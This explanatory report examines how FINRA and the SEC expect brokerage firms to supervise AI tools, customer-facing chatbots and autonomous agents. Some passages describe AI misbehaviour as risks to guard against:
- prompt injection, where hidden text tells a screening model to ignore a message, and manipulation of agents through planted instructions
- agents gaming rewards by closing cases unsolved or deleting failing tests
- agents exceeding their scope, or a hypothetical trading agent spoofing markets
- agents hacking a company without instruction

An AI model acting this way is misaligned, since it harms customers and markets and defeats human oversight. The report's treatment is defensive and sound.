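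FINRA softened this advice between 2024 and 2025. Notice 24-09 said that a firm's procedures "should address" technology governance, including model risk management, data privacy and integrity, and the model's reliability and accuracy. The equivalent sentence in the 2026 report says that the procedures "may consider the integrity, reliability and accuracy of the AI model." The report moves governance and model risk management to a general list of steps that firms "may want to consider". The report's section on generative AI does not explain the change.

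Even under the weaker wording, a firm that had never checked whether its model could recognize a problem could hardly show that its email review was reasonable under Rule 3110. But the weaker wording does help a firm that has tested its model thoroughly and lacks only a separate written policy on model risk, because FINRA would find it harder to argue that its guidance called for one.

When AI screens messages, the most dangerous error is failing to flag an incriminating one. A false alarm wastes a reviewer's time, but the reviewer can correct it. If the tool treats an incriminating email as harmless, probably nobody will read it, so a firm that checks only flagged messages cannot tell how many the tool missed.

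Suppose a tool screens 50,000 emails in a month and flags 1,000, but 49 of the 49,000 it does not flag should have gone to a reviewer. A random check of 300 unflagged emails has only about a 26% chance of finding at least one of those 49. The firm could check more, but serious misconduct is rare enough that finding it through random sampling soon takes a lot of reviewer time.

A better approach is to combine random checks with messages whose correct classification is already known. The firm could take 100 emails from past investigations, remove the names and see how many the tool flags. If it flags 92, the firm can examine the eight it missed. This test may still overstate how well the tool works, because past cases include only misconduct that somebody detected. The firm should therefore add new test messages, including some with vague wording, slang or more than one language.

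Generative AI is also harder to inspect than the keyword lists that firms have long used. A supervisor can read a list of 500 words and notice that "guarantee" is missing. A model's decisions depend on its training as well as its instructions, so reading the instructions is not enough. An employee who knows that a language model screens the mail might add text telling it to ignore the message. The supervisor needs test results for the first version, and new results whenever the instructions or the model change.

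This can be a lot of work when vendors keep changing their products. In *Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, Arroyave, who used to manage a broker-dealer's systems for archiving and supervising messages, listed "shifting third-party vendor capabilities" among the daily difficulties of meeting regulators' expectations.

FINRA's example of AI surveillance is a tool that summarizes possible evidence of market abuse or insider trading for a firm's "(human) compliance personnel". These reviewers should be able to open the original messages, because a summary could leave out the sentence that makes an exchange suspicious or the one that gives it an innocent explanation.

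### Do technology-neutral rules tell firms enough?

SIFMA, the main trade association for US broker-dealers and investment banks, has argued that existing laws and rules address the risks of AI. It wants regulators to apply them to new technology and avoid AI-specific rules, according to Investment Executive's *Hands off AI, SIFMA urges regulators*. One advantage is that a duty to supervise would still apply as the technology changes, while a rule written for today's chatbots could soon be out of date.

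Some lawyers also think firms have enough guidance. *AI Compliance Considerations*, a 2025 article republished on Mondaq, says FINRA has given "ample guidance" on broker-dealers' use of AI. Its first example is Notice 15-09, which covers trading algorithms and does not help a firm decide how many AI-written summaries to check or how to tell whether a model has left something out.

Firms appear to find it hard to turn general duties into procedures. *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026) reported that few financial firms had clear policies on human oversight of AI or on how vendors should handle cybersecurity. This suggests that telling firms their old duties still apply has not been enough to make them write policies. It does not prove that the rules are too vague, since firms may have been slow to act.

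In a letter to FINRA, the trade group SIFMA (2025) asked for a clearer definition of the communications that firms must keep because they relate to a firm's "business as such". Another trade group, the American Securities Association, wanted FINRA to hold a roundtable to consider defining the same phrase, according to ThinkAdvisor's *BDs Demand a Revamp of These FINRA Rules* (2025).

A clearer definition would help firms decide which AI logs to keep. Suppose a broker asks a chatbot to organize rough notes about a customer's retirement plans and then deletes the result. The broker has written about the firm's business, but only to software, so a technology-neutral rule does not make it obvious whether the firm has to keep the exchange. SIFMA's requests are consistent, since a firm can oppose new duties for AI and still want to know what its existing duties require.

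FINRA has mainly responded by helping firms with particular cases. It offered interpretations in Notice 24-09 and encouraged firms to discuss their AI plans with the FINRA analyst who monitors them. It has since held industry roundtables and published its list of common uses. It is also reviewing some rules individually. In July 2026 it asked for comments on its guidance about getting customers the best available price, partly because of changes in AI, according to Quadrant Regulatory's *FINRA Seeks Comment on Modernizing Best Execution Guidance*.

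These steps had produced little new AI guidance by spring 2026. FINRA's April progress report listed 16 completed rule changes and pieces of guidance under its modernization program, none specifically about AI. FINRA is now drafting guidance on AI tools, which could fill some of the gap.

For now, firms have to guess how much weight examiners will give FINRA's suggestions. *FINRA's GenAI Playbook*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, advises treating the 2026 report as "a preview of the questions examiners will be asking". This advice is prudent, but it can lead a cautious firm to treat optional suggestions as compulsory.

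The main gap is guidance on how much testing and review is enough. FINRA could fill it by publishing worked examples for common uses, as it did when explaining which algorithm designers must register. An example for document summaries could cover what to test, which logs to keep and how to choose a sample size, while leaving firms free to show that another method works just as well. A single required accuracy rate would not fill the gap, because an error in an internal summary usually matters less than a missed case of fraud.

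## Reviewing messages that AI writes to customers

A customer who gets an AI summary from a chatbot usually won't check it against the prospectus, although a broker who reads the same summary before a meeting can. FINRA has separate standards for what firms write to the public, and a registered principal must approve many of these messages before the firm uses them. In July 2026, FINRA proposed dropping most of this approval requirement, partly because of AI.

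### Three classes of message

FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* divides a firm's written messages, including electronic ones, into three classes by recipient. Institutional investors include government bodies, other broker-dealers and retirement plans with at least 100 participants. Anyone who is not an institutional investor is a retail investor, even without an account at the firm.

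| Class | Recipients | Review under the current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days | The firm's own risk-based procedures under Rule 3110 |
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within 30 days | A principal approves it before use, with some exceptions |
| Institutional communication | Institutional investors only | The firm's own written procedures, with training and follow-up if some messages go out unreviewed |

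The main exception covers retail communications that do not make a financial or investment recommendation or otherwise promote the firm's products or services. FINRA includes general market commentary and factual explanations of retirement accounts here. Posts in interactive online forums, such as social media status updates, are also exempt. The firm must still supervise both kinds of message as it supervises correspondence.

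The content standards apply to every class of message. A message must be fair and balanced, and it may not omit a material fact if the omission would mislead the reader. It also may not contain false, exaggerated or promissory claims. The rule has also banned most predictions of investment performance, but the SEC recently approved changes that will let firms share targeted returns (Almazora, 2026, *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*).

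### How the classes apply to AI

On May 10, 2024, FINRA added two answers about AI to its list of frequently asked questions on the rule. Under answer D.8, firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI tool generates them. Firms must also supervise AI-written messages and keep records of them.

Under answer B.4, the class of a chatbot's message depends on the message's nature and how many people receive it, so a single chatbot can produce all three classes. The firm must supervise each message under the rules for its class. In a footnote, FINRA adds that the SEC's Regulation Best Interest applies if a firm uses AI to recommend a security or an investment strategy to a retail customer. That regulation requires a recommendation to be in the customer's best interest.

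Neither answer explains when two chatbot messages count as the same communication. Suppose 40 customers ask about a fund in one week, and the chatbot gives each of them the same facts in slightly different words. The firm has sent either 40 pieces of correspondence or one retail communication. Treating the messages as one retail communication is safer, because otherwise a firm could avoid the approval requirement by having a model reword each copy of an advertisement. FINRA's filing rules also support this reading by analogy, since a firm does not have to refile an advertisement that it reuses without material change.

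### The same answer to one customer and to many

Suppose a customer, Maria Lopes, asks her brokerage firm's chatbot how she could get a monthly income from her savings. It replies:

> The Harbor Income Fund may suit investors who want monthly income. It has paid a dividend every month since 2015. Dividends are not guaranteed, and the fund's value can fall.

Harbor is a fictional mutual fund, and the firm has been a FINRA member for years. The answer promotes a particular product, so the exception for non-promotional messages does not apply. The firm should assume the answer is a recommendation under Regulation Best Interest. The table shows which review Rule 2210 requires when the firm uses the same words in different ways.

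| Use of the answer | Class | Review under the current rule |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gives it to Lopes alone | Correspondence | No approval before use. The firm's procedures determine whether anyone reads it later. |
| The chatbot gives it to 25 retail customers in 30 days | Correspondence | The same |
| The chatbot gives it to a 26th customer within those 30 days | Retail communication | A principal must approve it before use, and the firm must file it with FINRA within 10 business days of first use. |
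| The firm emails it to 5,000 customers | Retail communication | The same |
| The chatbot posts it in a live discussion on the firm's social media page | Retail communication in an interactive forum | The firm supervises it like correspondence and does not have to file it. |

A promotional answer written by AI needs a principal's approval once it reaches the 26th customer, but by then 25 people have already read it. The firm cannot know in advance how many customers will ask the same question, so to be safe, it would have to get approval for any promotional answer that might reach more than 25.

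### Why approval before use is hard for a chatbot

A principal can approve a finished brochure before customers see it, but a chatbot writes each answer after the customer asks, so the customer would have to wait for a principal to approve it. If a chatbot gives 4,000 answers a day and a principal spends one minute on each, reviewing a day's answers would take about 67 hours, which is full-time work for more than eight principals. Checking a fund's dividend history would take longer than a minute.

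Most of the chatbot's answers do not need advance approval today, because each goes to one customer and so counts as correspondence. Answers that the chatbot repeats are more difficult. A firm could have a principal approve a fixed set of answers and limit the chatbot to selecting from them, but would lose much of the benefit of using a language model. It could instead instruct the chatbot not to recommend or promote anything. It would then need to test whether the instruction works, especially when customers ask directly which fund to buy.

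The limit of 25 recipients is also a poor guide to the risk from AI. When people wrote every message, the number of recipients roughly indicated how much harm one mistake could do. A faulty chatbot can omit the same withdrawal fee from 10,000 different answers, and none would need a principal's approval because each is written for one customer. A leaflet with the same omission would need approval if the firm sent it to 30 people.

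### What FINRA proposed in July 2026

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), published on July 9, would replace the general requirement that firms approve communications before use with risk-based supervision. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2210* (2026), called this one of the most significant efforts in over a decade to modernize how broker-dealers review their communications.

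The rule change is still a proposal, so firms must still get a principal's approval wherever the current rule requires it. The comment period closed on September 11, and FINRA was still reviewing the comments in October. FINRA plans to file the proposal with the SEC in 2027 and can revise the text before then. The SEC can reject the proposal.

FINRA gave separate reasons for social media and AI. On social media, firms must decide whether a post is static, which requires approval, or interactive, which does not. This distinction has become hard to apply because users can comment on and share almost anything. With AI, the standard depends on how widely a message spreads and whether it promotes something, and the speed and volume of AI output make both harder to track. Commenters had also told FINRA that approval by a principal is poorly suited to extensive use of AI to review messages.

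Under the proposal, each firm would write procedures that determine which categories of retail communication a principal must approve before use. The procedures would have to be reasonably designed to ensure that messages meet the content standards. A firm that sent some messages without prior review would have to train its staff, document the training, check afterward that staff follow the procedures, and keep evidence of these steps for FINRA.

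FINRA took this standard almost entirely from the existing one for institutional communications. An obvious objection is that a pension fund's staff are better able to spot a misleading claim than someone like Lopes. FINRA's proposal partly addresses this by adding eight factors that firms should consider for retail messages:

1. how complex the product is, and how familiar the firm or its staff are with it
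2. the qualifications and experience of the people who prepared or endorsed the message
3. whether it recommends or promotes something
4. whether the product comes from an affiliate or another company
5. whether the message seems tailored to a particular audience or person
6. whether it includes performance data, rankings or comparisons
7. the medium and the method of distribution
8. any history of problems with the firm's or its staff's messages

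The list is not exhaustive, and FINRA does not weight the factors. The use of AI is not a factor in itself, which is consistent with technology neutrality. The number of messages a tool can produce is also not a factor, although volume is a large part of FINRA's reason for the change. A firm could consider volume under the method of distribution, but it would be better for FINRA to list it separately, because a fault in a high-volume tool affects many more people.

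In the notice, FINRA repeated its position that firms can use generative AI to help review messages as part of a reasonably designed supervisory system if they vet, test and monitor the tools.

### What would stay the same

The content standards would not change, and firms would remain fully responsible for what they send. A principal would still have to approve retail research reports before use.

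FINRA would also keep requiring a principal to approve any communication before the firm files it. If the Harbor answer reached 26 customers, the firm would no longer need approval before using it, but would still have to file it within 10 business days because it promotes a specific mutual fund. A principal would therefore see it within about two weeks. A principal might never see a similar answer about a product with no filing requirement, such as ordinary company shares.

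One proposed change would make FINRA's filing rules stricter by starting new firms' one-year review period at their first filing, instead of when their membership takes effect. During that year, firms must file widely distributed retail communications at least 10 business days before use. About 60% of the new firms that filed waited at least 91 business days before their first filing, which used up much of the review period under the current rule.

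The proposal would also change when firms must file fund advertisements containing rankings or comparisons that the fund company created itself. Firms must now file these before use and wait for FINRA's response, which took 17 business days on average in 2025. They could instead file within 10 business days after first use. FINRA acknowledges that investors could act on misleading claims before anyone corrects them, but considers the risk low because it found problems in only 13% of these filings.

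### Does a principal's approval work?

From 2023 to 2025, FINRA reviewed 4,501 retail communications that firms had to file before use and found that 24% did not fully comply with Rule 2210. It also reviewed 172,898 that firms filed after first use, and 10% of those did not comply. Some of the violations were only technical.

A principal must approve every communication before the firm files it, so principals had approved all of these, including the roughly 18,000 in which FINRA found problems. Approval by a principal clearly does not catch problems reliably. But the figures do not show how many more bad messages firms would have sent without it, and FINRA's data do not include the misleading drafts that principals rejected. A better test would compare approved messages with similar ones exempt from approval, such as interactive social media posts.

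The figures support FINRA's view that some messages need much closer review than others. Of the communications that new firms filed in their first year, 69% were noncompliant, and these made up more than four-fifths of all the noncompliant communications that firms filed before use. A firm's inexperience is therefore a good reason to check its messages before customers see them.

FINRA concedes that its proposal "may reduce oversight of some communications" but does not expect a material loss of investor protection. It did not estimate how many misleading messages would reach customers, and its data do not separate AI-written messages from others. FINRA's expectation is plausible for simple factual messages but largely untested for AI-written promotions.

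### The comment letters

Two individual specialists, two people who deal with firms' advertising compliance, and a credentialing body all wrote letters supporting risk-based review. None of them wrote on behalf of investors. Their main criticism was that FINRA had not explained how a firm could show that its new system was good enough.

The main argument in favor came from *Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, written by an advertising supervisor at the brokerage firm Osaic. Mannello wrote that the current rule often requires the same review for messages with very different levels of risk. A principal who spends the morning approving harmless posts has less time for an advertisement about a complex product.

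Collins also supported the change but asked whether a firm must review every item to decide how risky it is, or can rely on sampling, when a broker or an AI tool produces a large amount of material. Reading everything in order to sort it saves the firm little work, but with sampling, the firm may put a message in the wrong category. Collins asked FINRA to explain how it would judge a sampling program and to publish examples.

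Arroyave raised a similar concern about the term "reasonably designed", asking who would decide what was reasonable. He feared that firms would learn FINRA's interpretation only in an enforcement case. He also pointed out that a firm cannot review a message it failed to capture, for instance because a social media platform's software change broke the archiving vendor's connection. He wanted a safe harbor for firms that had checked their vendors carefully. A safe harbor would be fairer to small firms, but customers would lose protection if it covered firms that did not notice the missing messages for months.

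Arroyave argued that people should judge ambiguous language, such as "we killed that trade", because AI cannot reliably interpret slang or sarcasm. He gave no test results, and current models can handle many such phrases. A firm would do better to measure how often its own tool misreads such language than to assume that either the tool or a human reviewer is reliable.

Gupta wants firms to show that they control the system that writes the messages, and proposed borrowing methods that banks use for financial models. Before launch, a firm would test whether a tool writes messages that violate Rule 2210, such as by making misleading performance claims or omitting risk warnings. It would then monitor live output, send high-risk messages to a person, and have someone who is independent of the business that uses the tool challenge the results. This is the most useful suggestion in the letters because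 it gives "reasonably designed" a testable meaning. Gupta warned that without such requirements, firms could simply call their existing practice risk-based.

The International Council for Derivative Trading (ICFDT, 2026) objected to the factor on the preparer's qualifications. The council issues professional credentials and disclosed that it could benefit from a rule that gives them weight. It argued that firms have no good way to document a preparer's qualifications and might apply the factor to "whoever pressed the button" when AI writes the text. It asked FINRA to apply the factor to the person who validated the output and to have firms record that person's name.

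That record would also fix a problem in the current rule. When no principal approves a retail communication before use, FINRA requires the firm to record who prepared or distributed it. If a chatbot wrote and sent the message, it is unclear whose name the firm should record.

Before the proposal came out, the state regulators' association, NASAA (2025), wrote in a letter on FINRA's wider review of its rules that modernization should be "narrow and targeted" and put investor protection first. Replacing a general approval requirement is not a narrow change, so state regulators may well object when the SEC asks for comments.

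### What would replace approval of each message

The SEC has already allowed FINRA to drop a requirement for a principal's approval in another automated process. When an investment adviser places one large order for several clients, it later tells the broker-dealer how to divide the trade among them. FINRA's rule required a principal to approve late instructions. In July 2026, FINRA proposed ending this requirement because the approval had "limited utility" in an automated environment (FINRA, 2026). The SEC approved the change in September, and FINRA's October agenda set a compliance date of November 16.

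That change concerned a narrow back-office task. Reviewing messages to customers is harder because a misleading one can persuade someone to make a bad investment. Under the July proposal, the firm with the Harbor chatbot might adopt the following illustrative plan, which does not come from FINRA.

| Category of answer | Before the chatbot may use it | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about accounts, deadlines and orders | A principal approves the category after reviewing test results | Staff check a random sample each week |
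| Answers that name a fund | A principal approves the facts and warnings that must appear, and software blocks answers without them | A principal reads a larger sample each day |
| Performance comparisons and complex products | A principal approves each answer, or the chatbot passes the customer to a broker | Staff review complaints and repeated questions |

Under this plan, people still give approval in advance, but for most answers they approve a category and its controls rather than the text. The firm can no longer name a principal who read each promotional message before it went out. It should instead have evidence of how often the chatbot makes mistakes, which a signature on each message does not provide. The plan protects customers only if the firm collects that evidence and restricts the chatbot when the results are poor.

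The plan also depends on sorting answers correctly. Suppose 200 of the chatbot's 4,000 daily answers name a fund, and the sorting software misclassifies 3% of those 200 as simple facts. Six fund promotions a day would then go out without a check for the required warnings, or about 126 in a month of 21 business days. The firm would need to test the sorting software as carefully as the chatbot, and a principal should approve the sorting criteria.

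## Supervising AI agents at brokerage firms

The Harbor chatbot can mislead Maria Lopes, but she still has to decide whether to buy the fund. An AI agent could look up her savings, choose an amount and place the order itself, so a mistake could cost her money before anyone noticed. FINRA first gave guidance on agents in December 2025. Its suggestions became more specific over the following year, but none is binding.

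### The risks FINRA listed

*GenAI*, the generative AI section of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, describes agents as working toward goals "without predefined rules or logic programming". An agent moving accounts between firms works out the steps as it goes, whereas a conventional program follows steps that its programmers wrote.

Suppose a firm uses an agent to clear stalled account transfers. The agent reads the queue, finds out what is holding up each transfer and emails the customer for missing documents. Most of the risks on FINRA's list could arise here. The agent might submit a transfer that nobody approved, or go beyond its task and change an address while looking for a signature. It might copy a Social Security number into an email. If it lacks knowledge of the business, it might move a retirement account into an ordinary one and leave the customer with a tax bill. If its designers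 rewarded it for closing cases, it might close them without solving the problem. Its work may involve dozens of steps, so staff may be unable to work out afterward why it did any of this. Agents also share the general faults of generative AI, such as inventing facts.

Small error rates matter more in long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a transfer takes 20 steps, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. At 200 such transfers a day, about 36 would contain a mistake. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects its own, which is too pessimistic for a good agent. But it also ignores that one wrong fact can spoil every later step. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) similarly warns that joining several AI tasks in an investment process can create more risk than the sum of the risks of the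 separate steps.

*FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI* (2025), a summary by the law firm Covington, describes one of the risks as "unsupervised execution of regulated actions". Whether an agent can take regulated actions is a useful guide to how much attention it needs. An agent that opens accounts needs more attention than one that books meeting rooms, because opening an account without the required checks may put the firm in violation of securities rules.

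Agents also lack tacit knowledge, as Ruppert pointed out in the January 2026 blog post *Emerging Trend in GenAI*. An experienced clerk might phone an elderly customer whose transfer request arrives a day after a change of phone number, even if no written procedure requires the call. An agent might not call unless its instructions include this step.

To manage these risks, FINRA suggested in 2025 that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where a person should oversee its work, how to track its actions, and how to restrict what it can do. It added that supervision may need to suit the type and scope of each agent, so a single policy for all of them is unlikely to be enough. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) concluded from the report that FINRA expects firms using generative AI to have at least some human oversight, adapted quality-control testing, or both. Examiners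 will probably read it the same way, although FINRA said only that firms "may wish to consider" such questions.

### Six types of agent

FINRA's staff then asked many firms how they were using agents. Ruppert reported that firms were moving from discussion to early practical use, and sorted the agents into six types. The last column of the table gives an example of a mistake each type could make.

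| Type | What it does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational | Works out what a user wants from text or speech and carries out tasks across several systems | It treats a customer's question as an instruction |
| Software development | Writes, tests and fixes code, and manages infrastructure | It deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault |
| Fraud detection and prevention | Analyzes data and runs routine fraud checks | It blocks a genuine customer's payment |
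| Trade and anti-money-laundering surveillance | Monitors alerts and trading for signs of misconduct | It closes an alert that needed investigation |
| Process automation | Runs and adapts business processes across several systems | It skips a required check to finish sooner |
| Trade execution | Analyzes markets, generates strategies and executes trades | It trades in a way that nobody approved |

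Ruppert hoped the list would give the industry a common vocabulary, but the types overlap. For example, a conversational agent that accepts a customer's order and sends it to the market is also executing trades. A firm should therefore classify an agent by what it can do, whatever the vendor calls it. Ruppert gave no figures for how many firms use each type, so the list does not show whether trade execution agents are common or still experimental.

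### The safeguards in the 2027 report

FINRA was concerned that AI agents can act beyond their intended scope and compound errors that began as invented facts, Almazora reported. Its 2027 report, published on December 7, 2026, suggested safeguards that include limiting agents' access to systems, blocking them from trading, payment and account-modification systems, keeping detailed activity logs, and establishing clear authority to shut an agent down.

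Narrow access limits the damage if an agent strays from its task or someone manipulates it. The firm gives the transfer agent its own login, which only lets it read the queue and the accounts in it and send emails asking for documents. Running the agent under an employee's login would be easier but would give it access to everything the employee can open. Almazora reported that criminals increasingly steal brokers' logins to the platforms of clearing firms, which settle trades, because one login opens every account the broker handles. An agent using such a login would put the same accounts at risk if an outsider could manipulate it, such as by hiding instructions in a document it reads.

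The system itself has to block the agent from accounts with no pending transfer, because the agent may misread or ignore an instruction to stay out of them. If the agent opened one anyway, the failure would show up in the access records. Repeated refused attempts are also a warning, even though the control worked. Staff often add permissions for a one-off job and forget to remove them, so the firm should regularly compare the agent's permissions with its task.

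Denying an agent access to trading, payment and account-modification systems prevents its errors from directly causing losses. An employee can correct a bad draft in minutes, but the firm may never recover a payment sent to the wrong person. The transfer agent can therefore propose a new address, but an employee has to check it against the customer's documents and enter it.

An AI agent that is only allowed to propose account changes can still end up making them. If it saves its proposals in a folder that another program processes every night, it can change accounts without logging in to the account system. An employee who approves 300 proposals an hour without reading them gives the agent much the same power. The firm can look for both problems by checking who approved each account change and how long they took to review it.

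Detailed logs let the firm trace an agent's errors, as with other AI tools, but an agent's logs have to cover its actions as well as its text. For each task, the log should show who started it, which version of the model ran, what the agent opened, what it sent or changed, and who approved it. The agent should not be able to edit the log. The firm can also keep the agent's written reasoning, but a model's explanation of a decision does not always match what caused it.

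Gaps in a log are easy to miss because people rarely read it until something goes wrong. The firm can find them by comparing the log with an independent record. If the mail server recorded 212 emails from the agent on Tuesday and the log shows 198, 14 are missing from the log. Each month, someone who was not involved in the agent's transfers could also try to reconstruct ten finished ones from the log alone.

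For every hour the agent runs, the firm names someone who can stop it without asking the department that relies on it, so that shutdown is not delayed while staff debate whether a problem is serious enough. Canceling the agent's login is safer than telling it to stop, because it works even if the agent does not follow the command. As with a trading algorithm's kill switch, the procedure also needs to cover unfinished work, such as half-finished transfers. A drill can reveal failures in the procedure. For example, if a supervisor orders a stop at 2:00 p.m. and an email goes out at 2:09, either the shutdown took too long or another copy of the agent was still running.

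### Should an agent have access to trading systems?

FINRA's suggestion to keep agents out of trading systems is hard to reconcile with Ruppert's category of trade execution agents. An agent without access to a trading system can recommend a trade but cannot execute it.

Strictly speaking, FINRA has not contradicted itself. Ruppert described, but did not endorse, what firms had begun to explore, and the 2027 report suggests good practice. But a firm building a trading agent needs to know whether FINRA thinks it should stop, and Almazora mentioned no exception for such agents.

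The suggestion to withhold market access from agents makes most sense as a default for agents that don't trade, such as those that answer customers or clear transfers. FINRA requires designers of trading algorithms to register, which presupposes that firms will keep letting algorithms send orders. Because the suggestion is not binding, a firm can give a trading agent market access, but it should record its reasons and the controls it uses instead, since examiners are likely to ask for both.

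FINRA may have meant something stricter, that agents are not yet ready to trade. A reasonable argument for this is that testers can compare a conventional algorithm's behavior with its written rules, but an agent that invents strategies can do things nobody thought to test. A firm that accepted this argument would have a person approve each order, which is practical for an agent that makes 20 trades a day but not for one that makes 600.

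There is little evidence yet on how well AI agents invest. Debevoise described an AI-managed portfolio that had been ahead of the S&P 500 but was about 24% behind it after 12 weeks and later about 35% behind. One portfolio is not enough to judge agents in general, but it suggests that a firm should not end a pilot early because the first few weeks went well.

The suggestion also gives firms a reason to label an AI agent as an algorithm. That is difficult to justify under FINRA's definition of an agent if the system devises its own strategies, but a conventional trading program that uses a language model to interpret news is harder to classify. A system's freedom to change its own trading is a better guide to the controls it needs than its label.

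### An agent that changes its own strategy

Suppose a member firm lets an agent trade $5 million of the firm's money in the shares of 40 regional banks. Priya Nair, a strategist, chooses the banks, sets the agent's goal and directs its daily work. Tom Becker, a registered principal, supervises the desk. The firm sends its orders directly to exchanges.

A brokerage firm's AI agent might start by buying shares of banks whose deposits are growing and shorting those whose deposits are shrinking. Two days later, it might find that it can buy at lower prices by first entering several sell orders, which push the price down, and then cancelling them. This is spoofing, which is illegal, but nobody told the agent to do it. Several duties apply to the firm and its staff in this situation.

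| Duty | Who holds it | What it requires | Effect on the spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision under Rule 3110 | The firm, which has assigned the work to Becker | Procedures that cover the agent, review of its trades and surveillance for manipulation | Surveillance should detect the pattern, probably after some trades |
| Registration of algorithm designers | Nair, and the firm must make sure she registers | Examinations and yearly courses | Nair should recognize spoofing if she sees it |
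| Market Access Rule | The firm, whose chief executive certifies the controls each year | Automatic checks on every order | The checks limit total exposure but may pass each order because it looks normal |
| Recordkeeping | The firm | Records of orders, trades and supervisory reviews | The records show the canceled orders but may not show why the agent entered them |

Complying with one of these duties does not excuse a breach of another. If Nair is not registered, for example, the firm is in violation even if the agent trades perfectly. The firm must also keep exclusive control of its market access checks, which would be hard to show if the agent could raise its own limits.

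The recordkeeping duty is less clear. A firm has to keep records of its orders and trades, but the rules were not written with an agent's plans and discarded strategies in mind. Without records of these, an examiner might see that the agent canceled 90 sell orders but not that it did so to move the price. The firm would be wise to keep such records whether or not a rule requires it.

It is also unclear who is "primarily responsible" for the strategy the agent adopted on Wednesday, and FINRA does not appear to have addressed the question. Nair did not design that strategy. Becker supervises the trading but does not direct the design work. The engineers who built the agent gave it the ability to revise strategies but may know nothing about banks. Under the current wording, the best answer is Nair, because the duty to register extends to anyone who directs an algorithm's design or modification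 from day to day. That answer satisfies the registration rule but does little to protect the market if she first hears about the change on Friday.

Testing is a bigger problem, because people cannot test each change before release when an agent revises its strategy ten times a day. The firm could instead test a range of permitted behavior in advance. Nair might let the agent choose which of the 40 bank stocks to trade, how much to buy within its limit, and how long to hold them, up to five days. Anything outside that range, such as a new type of order or a cancellation rate above 50%, would stop the agent until someone had tested the change and Nair had approved it.

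FINRA has not said that it would accept this method, but the method would give Nair decisions she could reasonably answer for. The firm should check the orders themselves against the range, since the agent's summary of its own strategy may be incomplete. A limit on cancellations could have stopped Wednesday's spoofing even if the agent had described its strategy as "improving execution prices".

If the firm had bought the agent from a vendor, responsibility would be harder to assign. The exception for finished vendor algorithms may not apply, because a vendor can deliver a finished agent that has not yet formed a strategy, and the rule does not make clear who designs the strategy the agent later forms. A firm that sets the agent's goal and chooses the securities it trades probably counts as a designer, while a firm that only switches the agent on has a better case for the exception.

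### When nobody intended the violation

Fraud cases generally require scienter, meaning that someone intended to deceive or was extremely reckless. Neither Nair nor Becker meant to mislead the market. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall, a lawyer at Davis Polk, asked what could replace scienter when no person is behind a financial crime. Hall was responding to an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without human instruction.

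FINRA can avoid part of this problem by bringing a supervision case, which depends on whether the firm's supervisory system was reasonable and does not require proof that anyone meant to deceive. If the firm had no surveillance for canceled orders, good intentions would not be a defense. If staff ignored alerts for a week, regulators could also argue that the staff were reckless.

Liability is harder to establish when a firm is well run. Suppose the firm's surveillance detected the pattern within an hour and Becker shut the agent down at once. The firm might have a good defense to a supervision charge, and no person would have had the intent required for a fraud charge. Traders who sold too cheaply during that hour would still have lost money. The duty to supervise gives firms a reason to prevent such losses, but it does not ensure that someone is liable for every loss an agent causes.

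### What the SEC plans to examine in fiscal 2027

The SEC also examines broker-dealers, so the firm may have to explain its agent to both the SEC and FINRA. On October 23, 2026, the SEC (2026) announced its examination priorities for the fiscal year that began on October 1. They include broker-dealers' supervision and trading practices, as well as technologies that may affect market operations, compliance, fraud prevention and investor protection.

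The SEC's 2027 exam priorities use the term "super intelligence" for AI, not for a more powerful kind of system. An executive order of September 29 told federal agencies to use the term for what most people call artificial intelligence, according to *Six Takeaways From the SEC’s 2027 Exam Priorities* (Hunter, 2026).

The SEC's announcement does not mention agents, but examiners could review a trading agent when they examine supervision, trading practices or technology. The SEC also said that its list was not exhaustive and that it might adjust its focus during the year.

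Much of the attention to AI concerns attacks on firms. Law360's *SEC To Check Firms' Preparedness For AI Cyberattacks* reported that the SEC would scrutinize firms' use of AI to make sure they had guarded against cyberattacks. Examiners will test whether firms are ready for AI-generated phishing and for deepfakes, such as a fake voicemail from the chief executive ordering an urgent payment. The previous year's priorities focused more on what firms told people about their use of AI, according to a comparison by the law firm MoFo that Hunter cited.

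Agents give attackers another target. A fraudulent email that an employee would recognize might still deceive an agent that reads the firm's inbox. FINRA's suggested limits on access would help, because an attacker who took control of the transfer agent could not use it to make payments.

SEC examiners also plan to use AI in their own work, though the agency says it should supplement their judgment, not replace it. Hunter quoted the law firm Proskauer's view that examiners with these tools "may simply find more". That could matter for a firm with a trading agent, since a person could easily miss 90 suspicious cancellations among 40,000 orders. The SEC's examination handbook says that staff do not consent to AI notetaking tools in meetings during examinations, so a firm whose videoconferencing software writes summaries automatically needs to turn that feature off.

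The SEC will also continue to inspect FINRA's main regulatory programs and review some of its examinations of member firms, according to *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026). This gives the SEC a chance to notice if FINRA's examiners are overlooking AI agents.

The law firm Foley saw the SEC's fiscal 2026 priorities as consistent with a move away from "regulation by enforcement". SEC examiners can still refer findings to enforcement staff, and Hunter noted that the SEC has historically brought cases in the areas its examiners highlight.

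## How regulators judge whether supervision was reasonable

An examination can lead to an enforcement case, in which FINRA or the SEC must decide whether the firm's supervision was reasonable at the time. In published cases, the decision mostly depends on whether the supervisory system suited the firm's business, whether staff followed it, and whether anyone acted on warning signs.

A bad outcome does not prove a violation, and FINRA can bring a case even if no bad outcome occurred. FINRA (2024) fined the trading firm Flow Traders $50,000 after finding that the firm's limits on positions and order sizes were unreasonable. FINRA's published summary mentioned no runaway orders like Knight Capital's. The limits were stricter than the maximums in the firm's written procedures, but Flow Traders could not show that they would meaningfully restrict its exposure or that they matched how each stock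 normally traded.

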